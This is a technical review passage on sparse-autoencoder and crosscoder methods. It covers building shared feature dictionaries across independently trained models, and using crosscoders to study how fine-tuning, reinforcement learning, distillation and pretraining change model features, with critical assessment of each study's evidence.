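Researchers mostly use crosscoders to find differences between models. Several related methods instead aim to build a common dictionary for models that were trained independently. This would save labelling work, because each new model otherwise needs its own SAE and its own descriptions of thousands or millions of latents. With a common dictionary, researchers could write each description once. The methods are also relevant to universality, the hypothesis that separately trained models learn the same features. If a common dictionary describes several models almost as well as a dedicated SAE for each, that supports the hypothesis, unless the dictionary's training forced the agreement.

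### Two methods for image models

In a Universal Sparse Autoencoder (USAE), each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they all share one numbered list of latents. Each training step picks one model at random and encodes its activation, keeping only the $k$ largest latent activations. Every model's decoder then reconstructs its own model's activation from these $k$ values. The loss is the sum of all the reconstruction errors, so training favors latents that help reconstruct every model's activation.

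In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained a universal sparse autoencoder with 6,144 latents on three image models, ViT, SigLIP and DinoV2. More than 1,000 latents fired about equally often in all three. Others fired only in DinoV2, including several for perspective, such as lines converging on a vanishing point. The more often a latent fired in all three models at once, the more it tended to contribute to the reconstructions, with a correlation of 0.63. Part of this correlation is automatic, because a latent that fires often has more chances to fire in all three models at once and also adds more to the reconstruction.

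Only 23 to 38 per cent of the USAE's latents had a close match in an SAE trained on one of the models alone. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds also have many latents that don't match, so much of the mismatch may be ordinary variation between runs. Thasarathan and colleagues acknowledge that joint training selects concepts that all the models represent well, so the proportion of universal latents in a USAE is not an estimate of the proportion of universal concepts in the models.

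*SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) selects the same $k$ latents for every model on each input. It adds up the outputs of all the models' encoders and picks the latents with the largest sums. Each model keeps its own activations for those latents and sets the rest to zero. A second loss term, cross-reconstruction, trains each model's code to reconstruct the other models' activations through those models' decoders.

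The researchers tested SPARC on the image model DINO and on CLIP's image and text encoders. For each latent and model, they collected the labels of the 50 test images that activated the latent most, and measured how much the labels overlapped between models on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Selection of latents | With cross-reconstruction | Without cross-reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.80 | 0.73 |
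| Separate for each model | 0.26 | 0.17 |

A USAE scored 0.22. Most of SPARC's advantage comes from joint selection, which was also used during the test. A latent could fire in a given model only on images for which the combined vote had selected it, so the score doesn't show whether the same latents would be selected for each model independently.

### How SharedSAE works

SharedSAE, which Ognev and colleagues published in September 2026, applies these ideas to language models and also trains each model to select latents without the others. It first aligns the models' tokens with the algorithm developed for the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, extended to any number of models. Each aligned piece of text then goes through four steps:

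1. Each model $m$ encodes its own activation $h^m$ as latent activations, $a^m = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^m_{\mathrm{enc}}(h^m - b^m) + b^m_{\mathrm{enc}})$.
2. The method selects one set $I$ of $k$ latents for all the models. Half of the time the models vote jointly, and half of the time one randomly chosen model $u$ selects alone:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}_k\Big(\sum_m \frac{a^m}{\lVert a^m \rVert}\Big) \quad\text{or}\quad I = \mathrm{TopK}_k(a^u).$$

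3. Each decoder reconstructs its own model's activation from the selected latents, $\hat h^m = b^m + \sum_{i \in I} a^m_i d^m_i$.
4. Each decoder also reconstructs its model's activation from every other model's code, after rescaling that code to the right overall size. Call this reconstruction $\hat h^{m \to m'}$.

With $N$ models, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_m \frac{\lVert h^m - \hat h^m \rVert^2}{\lVert h^m \rVert^2} + \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{m \neq m'} \frac{\lVert h^{m'} - \hat h^{m \to m'} \rVert^2}{\lVert h^{m'} \rVert^2},$$

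plus a small term that revives dead latents. The models share no weights. What they have in common is the list of latents, and each model has its own decoder vector for every latent on it. Unlike in a crosscoder, each model also has its own activation for each latent.

Dividing each model's vote by its length prevents a model with large activations from choosing all the latents. Suppose two models vote on three latents and only one can be selected:

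| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations in model A (length 5) | 3 | 4 | 0 | |
| Activations in model B (length 500) | 300 | 0 | 400 | |
| Sum without normalisation | 303 | 4 | 400 | latent 3 |
| Model A, normalised | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | |
| Model B, normalised | 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | |
| Sum with normalisation | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | latent 1 |

With normalisation, the vote selects the one latent that both models use, instead of model B's highest-scoring latent, which model A doesn't use at all.

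Ognev and colleagues studied four models whose activation lengths differ by three orders of magnitude. In a smaller test run without normalisation, Gemma-3 had 93 per cent of the vote on which latents to use. Scaling the activations beforehand, as crosscoder code often does, still left the models with between 7 and 40 per cent each. Normalising the votes gave each about 25 per cent. Average reconstruction quality hardly changed, at 91.9 per cent of a dedicated SAE's without normalisation and 93.0 per cent with it. Checking only the reconstructions could therefore miss that one model's votes determined nearly all the latents used.

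### Reconstruction quality on four models

The main experiment used base models from four developers: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. Ognev and colleagues took activations from about 85 per cent of the way through each model, at 3.9 million aligned positions in educational web text. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents, with 128 selected at a time.

| FVE | Gemma-3 | Average of the other three | Average of all four |
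|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated SAEs | 0.868 | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| SharedSAE, each model selects alone | 0.821 | 0.798 | 0.803 |
| SharedSAE, joint selection | 0.825 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| USAE | 0.787 | 0.751 | 0.760 |
| SPARC, joint selection | 0.631 | 0.766 | 0.732 |
| SPARC, each model selects alone | 0.251 | 0.734 | 0.613 |
| Crosscoder | 0.233 | 0.687 | 0.574 |

SharedSAE keeps 96.6 per cent of the dedicated SAEs' average FVE when each model selects latents on its own, so sharing one list of latents reduces reconstruction quality only slightly.

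The crosscoder's last place is weak evidence against crosscoders. Ognev and colleagues wrote their own implementation, which they say they checked against published results. Much of the crosscoder's shortfall comes from Gemma, whose activations have the most extreme scale, so the result may depend on how the implementation balanced the four models. Jiralerspong and Bricken's ordinary crosscoder reached 0.817, though it covered only two models and had four times as many latents. But a crosscoder is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it must use the same latent activation for all four models.

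When SharedSAE reconstructed one model's activation from another model's code, the FVE averaged 0.749, compared with 0.663 for SPARC and 0.640 for the USAE. The SharedSAE and SPARC figures are somewhat generous, because the target model helped select the latents and its own activation set the scale of the reconstruction. In a stricter test, Ognev and colleagues let only the source model select the latents and fixed the scale in advance. They then inserted the reconstruction into the target model and measured its next-token performance, counting its performance with the average activation as 0 per cent. The target kept 92 to 96 per cent of its performance, against 95 to 97 per cent with its own code, so one model's code contains most of what another model needs to predict the next token. The target's next-token probabilities did change more than with its own code, with a KL divergence about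 twice as large.

### Joint selection and solo selection

Good reconstruction doesn't require the models to use the latents in the same way. One simple check is the effective number of models per latent. Let each of the four models select alone, and let $n_1$ to $n_4$ count how often each one picks a given latent. Then

$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{(n_1+n_2+n_3+n_4)^2}{n_1^2+n_2^2+n_3^2+n_4^2}.$$

$N_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 4 if all four models select a latent 100 times each, and 1 if only one model ever selects it. Counts of 100, 100, 50 and 50 give 3.6. SharedSAE scored 3.88 and 3.90 on two measures of this kind, but randomly pairing latents of similar frequency gave 3.65 and 3.43. These measures don't account for which tokens a latent fires on, so two models could score well while using it for unrelated things.

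A better check is to correlate a latent's activations in different models over the same text. SharedSAE's latents had a median correlation of 0.785 when the active latents were selected separately for each model. Matching the latents of dedicated SAEs after training gave 0.428, even though several latents could share one partner, which favored the dedicated SAEs. Two SAEs of the same Qwen3 model with different seeds reached only 0.770.

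The way latents are selected during the test makes a large difference:

| Median correlation between models | Joint selection | Each model selects alone |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 0.937 | 0.000 |
| SharedSAE | 0.901 | 0.785 |
| USAE | – | 0.000 |
| Dedicated SAEs, matched afterwards | – | 0.428 |

SPARC is ahead under joint selection, but its median falls to zero when each model selects latents independently. Joint selection raises the correlation because it makes the models' latents fire on the same tokens. Suppose a joint vote selects a latent on 4 of 1,000 tokens, where its activations are 1, 1, 3 and 3 in model A and 1, 3, 1 and 3 in model B. The activations are uncorrelated across those 4 tokens, but the correlation over all 1,000 is 0.80 because the latent is zero in both models on the other 996. A high correlation under joint selection can therefore come almost entirely from the selection.

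SPARC's models agree on some latents despite its result of zero. On an average token, all four models independently selected 49 of the same 128 latents, compared with 59 for SharedSAE. But Gemma used only 7,719 latents on its own, while OLMo used 31,097. Pairs that include Gemma had median correlations of 0.74 to 0.77, measured on this small group of common latents. The other pairs had medians of zero, measured on 25,000 to 31,000 latents, most of them rare. SPARC's models therefore agree mostly on about a quarter of its dictionary.

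The comparison also used a SPARC dictionary trained for 8 passes over the data, instead of the 64-pass version in the reconstruction table. More training might help SPARC, but short training alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because three-model versions of SharedSAE trained for 8 passes had median correlations of about 0.79.

### How much agreement the loss imposes

SharedSAE's training rewards agreement directly, whereas dedicated SAEs have no such incentive. The factor of 1.8 therefore can't show that the models are more alike than matching had suggested. Ognev and colleagues measured the effect of the cross-reconstruction term by removing it in a smaller run:

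| | With cross-reconstruction | Without |
|---|---|---|
| FVE relative to dedicated SAEs | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| Median correlation between models | 0.874 | 0.698 |
| FVE from another model's code | 0.602 | 0.042 |

Without the term, each model's own reconstruction was just as good, but the models' codes agreed less and were barely usable for reconstructing one another's activations. Many dictionaries seem to describe the models about equally well, and the loss favors one in which their codes agree. The result is still informative about universality, because agreement would have reduced reconstruction quality more if the models represented very different things. It also suggests that much of the mismatch between separately trained SAEs comes from arbitrary choices in how each dictionary divides the same information.

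The method is much less informative about concepts that only one model has. In a joint vote, a latent that only one model activates needs four times the normalised activation of a latent that all four activate equally, and it contributes nothing useful to the other models' reconstructions. Ognev and colleagues looked for exclusive latents in the encoders' outputs without selection and confirmed only 24, or 0.07 per cent of the dictionary. Because training favours shared latents, this low count doesn't mean that the models have almost no exclusive concepts. Such concepts could be in the fifth of the variance that the dictionary doesn't explain.

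The latents' effects on the models' output are more independent evidence, since the loss doesn't train these effects. For 280 latents, Ognev and colleagues added the latent's decoder vector in each model and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19, against zero for mismatched latents. This somewhat understates the agreement because it doesn't count translations. For example, a latent for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese words with the same meaning in Qwen. However, most of the 280 latents were chosen partly for their high correlations, so they aren't typical of the dictionary. In a test of 12 latents, steering with those for geological layers and text in capitals worked in all four models, while steering with those for single tokens, such as month names, worked in none.

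### Adding a model after training

A model left out of the original training is a better test of universality, because it can't have influenced which latents the dictionary contains. Ognev and colleagues trained SharedSAE on three of the models, froze it, and attached the fourth. They repeated this with each model left out in turn. The new model gets its own encoder and decoder, which train half the time on latents that the original models select and half the time on latents that the new model selects.

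When the new model selected the latents alone, its FVE was 97 to 98 per cent of a dedicated SAE's. This is little evidence of universality, because training on its own selections is much like training an ordinary SAE. But the FVE was still 94 to 96 per cent of a dedicated SAE's when the three original models selected the latents, so which latents matter for a piece of text seems to depend only slightly on which of these models processes it.

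The same procedure worked for Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks use a different kind of attention, and for the chat-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. Attaching a model requires as many new weights as giving it its own SAE, so sharing a dictionary reduces the labelling work but not the training. The evidence is limited to English text and to models of about one or two billion parameters.

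### An adapter for each model

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, first translate the models' activations into a common space and only then train a dictionary. Each model has one linear adapter into the space and one out of it, and all the models share two small networks. The training loss includes self- and cross-reconstruction, as in SharedSAE. A contrastive term also pulls together the vectors that different models produce for the same text and pushes apart those for different texts.

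They trained this interface in August 2026 on versions of Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. They then trained a single TopK SAE on the common space, with 32,768 latents and 32 active at a time. To measure agreement, they divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in either. This overlap was 0.59 to 0.61 for every pair, compared with about 0.001 by chance. An overlap of 0.6 means two models share about 24 of their 32 active latents.

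They attached OLMo-2-7B afterwards by training only its two adapters, and its overlap with the other models was 0.60 to 0.61. The SAE had never received OLMo's activations, so this tests whether the dictionary can be reused. But OLMo's adapter was trained to reproduce the other models' average vector for each text. If it did this perfectly, the SAE would give almost the same latents whatever OLMo's own features were. The overlap therefore measures how well the models can be translated into the common space, not whether they would divide their activations into the same features.

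Before training, Kim and colleagues tested whether a simple linear map could match each candidate model's activations to Llama's, and they rejected five of the nine candidates, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. The map matched at least 98.6 per cent of activations to the right text among 4,096 in the accepted models, and at most 4.7 per cent in the rejected ones. The results therefore apply to models that had already passed this similarity test. The rejected models don't necessarily have different concepts, since a smaller Gemma-3 model worked well in SharedSAE, which trains a full encoder for each model.

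The common SAE also loses more information than dedicated ones. Replacing a model's activation with the common SAE's reconstruction raised the next-token loss by 0.19 to 0.40, which is 2.3 to 5.7 times the increase with a dedicated SAE. Kim and colleagues describe the same results as keeping 94 to 99 per cent of a dedicated SAE's usefulness, because their baseline is setting the activation to zero, which raises the loss far more.

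### A dictionary with shared and private parts

In November 2026, Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a dictionary that also has room for what each model doesn't share. It projects all the models' activations to the same number of dimensions and uses one encoder for all of them. Each latent $j$ has a learned gate $g_j$ between 0 and 1, which divides its activation between a shared decoder and a private decoder for each model:

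$$\hat h^m = \sum_j g_j z^m_j\, d^{\mathrm{shared}}_j + \sum_j (1-g_j)\, z^m_j\, d^{m}_j.$$

The loss pushes the gates towards 0 or 1 and encourages similar activations of the shared latents across models. It also trains the shared part to reconstruct each activation without the private part. In a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, by contrast, the researcher fixes the number of shared and reserved latents in advance.

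Zhu and Luo tested the method only on image models. For ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the whole dictionary had an average FVE of 0.60, the shared part alone 0.54 and the private parts alone 0.11. The loss trains the shared part to reconstruct activations on its own but has no such term for the private parts, so these figures don't show that the models share 90 per cent of what the dictionary captures.

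They also compare the 0.54 with cross-reconstruction scores of 0.41 for SPARC and 0.20 for a USAE, but cross-reconstruction uses another model's code, whereas the 0.54 comes from reconstructing each model's activation from its own code. A shared decoder could score well on own-code reconstruction even if some of its latents fired only for ViT and others only for DINOv2. Matching images between models through the shared part is a more direct test. It worked up to a hundred times better than matching through the private parts or the projected activations, but success rates were still generally low.

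Zhu and Luo later attached CLIP using a trained linear adapter and a new private decoder. Its FVE was 0.83 in total and about 0.5 for the shared part, so the private part added far more than it did for the original three models. The division between shared and private also depends on how strongly the loss pushes the gates towards 0 or 1, and Zhu and Luo know of no principled way to choose that strength.

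## What crosscoders report about training

Several groups have used crosscoders to compare versions of one model from different stages of training and find out whether later training gives the model new features or changes how it uses existing ones. Their answers differ, partly because they studied different kinds of training and partly because some of their crosscoders tend to overcount new features.

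### Why reinforcement learning generalises

A model trained by reinforcement learning (RL) on mathematics often also improves on unrelated tasks, while a model trained to imitate worked solutions can get worse at them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the cause of this difference in the models' features. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. In RL, it wrote its own solutions and received a reward only for a correct final answer. The table gives some of the accuracies.

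| Model and benchmark | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics (MATH500) | 26.0% | 68.4% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 20.1% | 19.6% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, science (SciQ) | 78.5% | 51.8% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (MATH500) | 40.0% | 69.2% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 77.6% | 30.1% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science (SciQ) | 86.9% | 79.4% | 90.7% |

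Qwen3-4B initially did no better on CommonsenseQA than guessing among the five options for each question, so some of its large gain may come from learning to handle the question format.

Shi and colleagues trained a crosscoder on each tuned model and its base, and another on all three versions together. These were L1 crosscoders with a penalty strength of 2. Most latents were shared, with relative decoder norms near 0.5. After SFT, a substantial number had norms above 0.8, some close to 1, and others were close to 0. After RL, very few were near 0 or 1. The crosscoder for all three versions showed the same pattern. The results are histograms without counts, so they don't show how many latents were specific to each model. The 0.8 threshold is also lenient, because a latent can reach it with a base decoder vector a quarter as long as its tuned one.

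Shi and colleagues conclude that SFT adds many specialised features and discards old ones, while RL mostly preserves what the base model has. They did not use Latent Scaling or any other test of whether the base model's activations lack the supposedly new concepts. In the similar RL comparison by Minder and colleagues, almost all the latents that an L1 crosscoder labelled as exclusive were mislabelled.

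The contrast between SFT and RL could still be real, since the same penalty applied to both. But an L1 penalty produces more false exclusives when concepts differ more in strength between the models, and SFT probably changed the activations more than RL did, because it used a learning rate 50 times as large and trained the model on another model's writing. The histograms are reasonable evidence that SFT changed the representations more, but weak evidence that it added features.

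They also saved five snapshots during each training run and compared the 50 most exclusive latents in each. The SFT lists were stable from early on, while the RL lists had almost nothing in common until late in training. They interpret this as RL continually reorganising the model's features. However, each snapshot had its own crosscoder, and they warn that latents with the same number in separately trained crosscoders need not correspond. If nearly all the RL latents have norms close to 0.5, the ranking could also be unstable simply because tiny differences decide which 50 come first. The list would then change from one crosscoder to the next even if the model hardly changed.

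### The latents said to control generalisation

To explain the wider gains from RL, Shi and colleagues collected questions from five non-mathematical benchmarks that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right. They took both models' activations at the final token, encoded each using only that model's part of the encoder, and scored latents by how much more active they were in the RL model. They kept the latents that scored above 20 per cent of the maximum on every benchmark, which left 50 for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. Some of the lists for different benchmarks overlapped by 80 per cent or more, which they took as a sign of a general mechanism.

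Encoding each model separately is the method that Yu and colleagues found unreliable for similar models. Let $m$ be the average of the two activations and $\Delta$ their difference. Before the ReLU, the difference between the two readings is

$$W^{\mathrm{RL}} h^{\mathrm{RL}} - W^{\mathrm{base}} h^{\mathrm{base}} = (W^{\mathrm{RL}} - W^{\mathrm{base}})\,m + \tfrac{1}{2}(W^{\mathrm{RL}} + W^{\mathrm{base}})\,\Delta.$$

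Only the second term reflects what RL changed. The first depends on the poorly determined difference between the encoder matrices, so it can be large even if the two models are identical. If activations at the end of multiple-choice questions are similar across benchmarks, the first term would also be large for the same latents each time. The overlap could therefore arise without any general mechanism, especially if the two encoders started from different random weights.

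Interventions are a better test, because they don't depend on how the latents were chosen. Setting the selected latents to zero made the RL models fail on 14 to 46 per cent of the selected questions. Setting them to a fixed high value in the base models corrected some wrong answers. Two further benchmarks, LogiQA and PIQA, were not used in the selection. The table compares the base models' gains with what they would get by answering at random.

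| Benchmark | Random answers | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 36.3% | 12.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 36.0% | 24.4% |
| HeadQA | 20–25% | 21.2% | 14.3% |
| SciQ | 25% | 38.0% | 55.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 33.3% | 40.0% |
| LogiQA | 25% | 23.3% | 24.0% |
| PIQA | 50% | 28.2% | 32.9% |

The comparison matters because the questions were selected so that the RL model got every one right and the base model got every one wrong. Any disturbance can therefore only lower the RL model's score and raise the base model's. About half of the gains are no larger than random answers would produce, including all four on the benchmarks not used for selection. The larger gains, such as those on SciQ, are harder to explain this way. But the test had no control with randomly chosen latents, and it left out questions that the base model already answered correctly, which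 the same intervention might make it get wrong.

Shi and colleagues think the base model already has the relevant knowledge and that RL strengthens the signals that make the model use it. That is plausible, especially for a model that performs at chance before RL, but the interventions don't yet establish that these particular latents are the signals.

### Tool use and a single latent

Shportko and colleagues studied RL that teaches a more specific skill, tool calling, in which a model writes a request in a fixed format that another program can carry out. They compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained to call tools. They trained 48 crosscoders with TopK sparsity, 12 of them standard and 36 of them Dedicated Feature Crosscoders, which reserve latents for each model. The crosscoders' training samples were half ordinary web text and half examples of tool use.

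In the first test, the model answered 100 new prompts with its activations replaced by the crosscoder's reconstruction. The RL model called a tool listed in the prompt 19 per cent of the time with its own activations. With the reconstruction, the rate averaged 50.1 per cent. All 48 crosscoders increased it, by between 7 and 64 percentage points. The base model's rate rose from 0 to 6.8 per cent, but it only named tools in prose and never produced the required format.

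A model can do better with an imperfect reconstruction of its own activations if the reconstruction leaves out components that favour the wrong answer. Suppose an activation contains a component of strength 2 that favours calling a tool, which is the desired answer, and one of strength 2.5 that favours asking the user for clarification. The model asks for clarification. If the dictionary has a latent for only the first component, the reconstruction loses the second and the model calls a tool. A dictionary trained on so much tool-use text is likely to be biased in this way. Shportko and colleagues suggest a related explanation, that the limit on active latents acts as a regulariser and discards irrelevant components. Across the 48 crosscoders, the size of the reconstruction error had almost no correlation with the improvement (0.08), so which components the dictionary discards seems to matter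 more than the amount it discards.

The improvement therefore doesn't show that RL stored tool use in a few new latents. Standard crosscoders produced a slightly larger gain than partitioned ones, 32.9 points compared with 30.5. An ordinary SAE trained on the same text might have a similar effect, and one trained without the tool-use examples would show how much of the gain comes from the data. If the encoder also received the RL model's activations, as it did in training, some information about which tool to call could pass directly from the RL model to the base model, which might explain the base model's small gain.

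The second test steered the RL model with individual latents. At layer 13, steering with one latent reserved for the RL model raised the rate of correct tool calls by 65 points, with a 95 per cent interval of 48 to 82. This latent fires on formatting markers around tool calls and responses. Steering with one latent raised the rate by at least 35 points in seven of the nine layers tested. In a standard crosscoder, the best single latent raised the rate by 47.5 points, and the largest gain, 70 points, required 33 latents.

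These results show that one latent can trigger tool calls when its contribution is 32 times its normal size, but not that the skill is located in that latent. A more direct test would be to remove the latent's normal contribution and check whether tool calls stop, but the paper discusses suppression only as a possible use. Shportko and colleagues also used the same 40 prompts to choose the best steering strength and to measure its effect, and they did not repeat the result on new prompts.

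The score measures how readily the model calls a tool more than how well it chooses one. In a published example, the unsteered model says the user's request is unclear and asks for details. The steered model invents a request to split a list of numbers into chunks, then calls a suitable tool. The steered model's answer counts as correct because the scoring checks only the format and whether the tool is on the tool list. Shportko and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the model's tendency to make tool calls, and they don't claim that the base model entirely lacked the ability.

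### Distilled reasoning models

Many small reasoning models come from distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the long solutions of a stronger one. In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) compared Qwen models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Their L1 crosscoders had 32,768 latents and trained on 400 million tokens, half of them from solutions written by DeepSeek-R1.

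Most latents were shared, with numbers falling roughly exponentially towards the latents specific to either model. Among the 100 weighted most towards the distilled model, some fired when the model doubted its reasoning, often at the word "Wait", and others when it checked a calculation. The average relative norm was highest for the 14-billion-parameter pair, which Baek and Tegmark took to suggest that larger models may gain more new features. But that average also rises if distillation makes all activations larger, so it is a poor measure of how many features are new.

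Some of the 100 latents that leaned most towards the base model also fired on reasoning, as we would expect if the crosscoder had split a shared concept between two latents. Baek and Tegmark think the base model's latents only detect the word "wait". Steering with these latents did not make the base model correct itself more often, and it rarely corrects itself anyway. This suggests that the two models behave differently, but the base model might still represent doubt in text that it reads.

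An ablation test removed latents that fired often on words such as "Therefore", "Alternatively" and "Wait". The distilled model's scores for those words dropped sharply, while the base model's hardly changed. However, the test used only latents whose decoder vectors are longer in the distilled model. Removing such a latent subtracts a larger vector from that model's activation, so a larger effect is expected there even if both models have the concept.

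The steering examples show more about what the latents do. Adding one decoder vector made the distilled model answer "What is 5-1?" with a long series of checks using coins, fingers and apples. Another made it solve a number sequence with much less hesitation. The study did not check for shrinkage or decoupling, which Minder and colleagues described only a month later. The study shows that a few latents can change how long a distilled model reasons, but not that distillation created them.

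### Following latents through pretraining

A crosscoder can also be trained on activations from many snapshots of one model during pretraining. Each latent then has a decoder vector for every snapshot, and plotting the lengths of these vectors against the training step shows when the feature appears, grows or fades. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* with 32 snapshots each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from random weights to step 143,000.

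The latents followed two main patterns. Some, mostly for single tokens, had decoder vectors with substantial norms from the start. These norms dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly declined. Most of the other latents began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Once formed, most of these persisted for more than 60 per cent of the snapshots. Their directions after step 1,000 were almost perpendicular to their earlier ones, and then rotated more slowly.

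Simple features tended to appear first. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that depend on the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which help the model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. For 100 randomly chosen latents in the smaller model, complexity, as rated by a language model, correlated moderately (0.31) with the time of the peak.

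Ge and colleagues think the first phase of training mainly teaches the model how often words and pairs of words occur. The model's predictions came close to these frequencies during the early, rapid fall in loss, before most features had formed. Features that formed later affected performance on specific tasks. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", latents for plural nouns formed before latents marking the end of the phrase between the subject and the verb. Removing a few tens of latents was enough to disrupt performance.

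These curves are useful only if a short decoder vector means that the snapshot lacks the concept. Ge and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers to predict, from one snapshot's activations alone, whether a latent fires. The classifiers' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the decoder lengths, so the concept is generally harder to detect in snapshots where its decoder vector is short. This check is more direct than those in the studies of SFT, RL and distillation, but it used a dictionary of only 6,144 latents.

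The sparsity rule here also differs from a plain L1 penalty. Each latent must exceed a learned threshold to fire, and the penalty grows with the hyperbolic tangent of its contribution $x$ to each snapshot. Its slope is $1 - \tanh^2 x$, which is 0.99 at $x = 0.1$ and about 0.01 at $x = 3$, so the penalty shrinks weak contributions almost as much as L1 would but strong ones very little. A feature that grows gradually could therefore stay close to zero for a while and then seem to appear more suddenly than it did.

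The penalty also allows a problem similar to Latent Decoupling, because it is summed over snapshots. One latent that covers all 32 snapshots incurs the same penalty as three that each cover a different stretch of training. Ge and colleagues found three such latents for long passages of repeated text. Each appeared abruptly and disappeared when the next replaced it, although the model had some version of the concept throughout. Larger dictionaries divided the concept further.

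| Latents in the dictionary | 6,144 | 12,288 | 24,576 | 49,152 | 98,304 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents for repeated text | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Such splitting is reportedly rare and mainly affects latents that fire often. When it happens, a small change in when a single feature is active can make one latent disappear and another appear. The classifier check used the dictionary size at which this example split least.

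### New latents after accuracy levels off

*Crosscoding Through Time* used fewer snapshots but three model families (Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM), with models of about one billion parameters. Its L1 crosscoders each had 16,384 latents and covered two or three snapshots. Pythia's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance at 128 million training tokens to above 90 per cent at 4 billion. Accuracy then stayed about the same up to 286 billion tokens, but new latents became important during that period, including one for nouns formed from verbs. Early latents tended to detect specific word endings, such as "-ists", while later ones detected broader grammatical categories.

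In BLOOM, several early latents for grammar worked in only one language. The number of important latents shared between languages was higher at the end of training than at either earlier snapshot, especially for languages in the Latin script. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer with the other languages, and many of the latents Hindi did share were for punctuation.

The study measures a latent's importance by its estimated effect on the model's choice between a right and a wrong verb. For snapshots A and B, the relative effect is

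$$\mathrm{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\mathrm{IE}^B_i|}{|\mathrm{IE}^A_i| + |\mathrm{IE}^B_i|},$$

where $\mathrm{IE}$ is the effect of setting the latent to zero, estimated from the model's gradients. When the researchers actually removed the most important latents one at a time, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.945 with the relative damage in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo. Relative decoder norms managed 0.787 and 0.843. The advantage is unsurprising because the first measure is designed to estimate the damage. The more useful result is that decoder length can be a poor guide to when a latent matters. For one type of sentence, its correlation between the two earliest Pythia snapshots was only 0.316.

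Neither measure can establish that a feature is new. A feature may exist long before the model uses it for verbs, and the study sets estimated effects below 0.1 to zero, so it can miss a weak early effect. The list of latents also suggests splitting. In OLMo, one latent for regular plural nouns matters only at 4 billion tokens and another only at 33 billion, while one for plural objects matters mostly at 3 trillion. The two plural-noun latents more likely represent much the same concept at different snapshots, as in the example of repeated text, than show that OLMo lost and relearned plurals.

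### New features or new uses

The studies support different answers for different kinds of training, and only one study directly tested whether the earlier model's activations lacked the concept.

| Study | Training | Sparsity rule | Reported change | Direct test for the concept in the earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Pretraining | Threshold and tanh penalty | Most features are new | Linear classifiers |
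| *Crosscoding Through Time* | Pretraining | L1 | New features continue to appear | None |
| Baek and Tegmark | Distillation from written solutions | L1 | Some reasoning features are new | None |
| Shi and colleagues | SFT | L1 | Many features are new | None |
| Shi and colleagues | RL on mathematics | L1 | Mostly existing features | None |
| Shportko and colleagues | RL on tool use | TopK | A few features specific to the RL model | None |

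Pretraining is the clearest case of a model gaining new features. It starts from random weights, so the model must acquire nearly all its features then, and the classifier check supports the crosscoder's results. Exactly how many features appeared, and when, is less certain because of splitting. The other forms of training start from a capable model and use far less data, so it is reasonable to expect fewer new features from them. Pythia was trained on about 286 billion tokens, while the models in the RL study were trained on 47,000 problems.

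The main conflict is about reasoning. Baek and Tegmark found new features after distillation, but Yu and colleagues found that on-policy distillation mainly changed how a student used existing ones. Both results could be right, because the model in the first study imitated another model's solutions, while the model in the second learned from feedback on its own solutions. In three of Yu and colleagues' four comparisons, the student was the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model that Baek and Tegmark had examined, so any reasoning features created by imitating DeepSeek-R1 were already there when on-policy distillation began. The contrast between SFT and RL fits the same pattern, in which a model gains more new features when it learns from text it did not write.

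But the sparsity rule alone could produce much of this pattern. All the studies that report new features from imitation used an L1 penalty. On Gemma 2 2B, the L1 crosscoder had more than twenty times as many latents labelled chat-exclusive as the BatchTopK one, a large enough difference to change the conclusion from "mostly existing features" to "many new ones" for the same pair of models.

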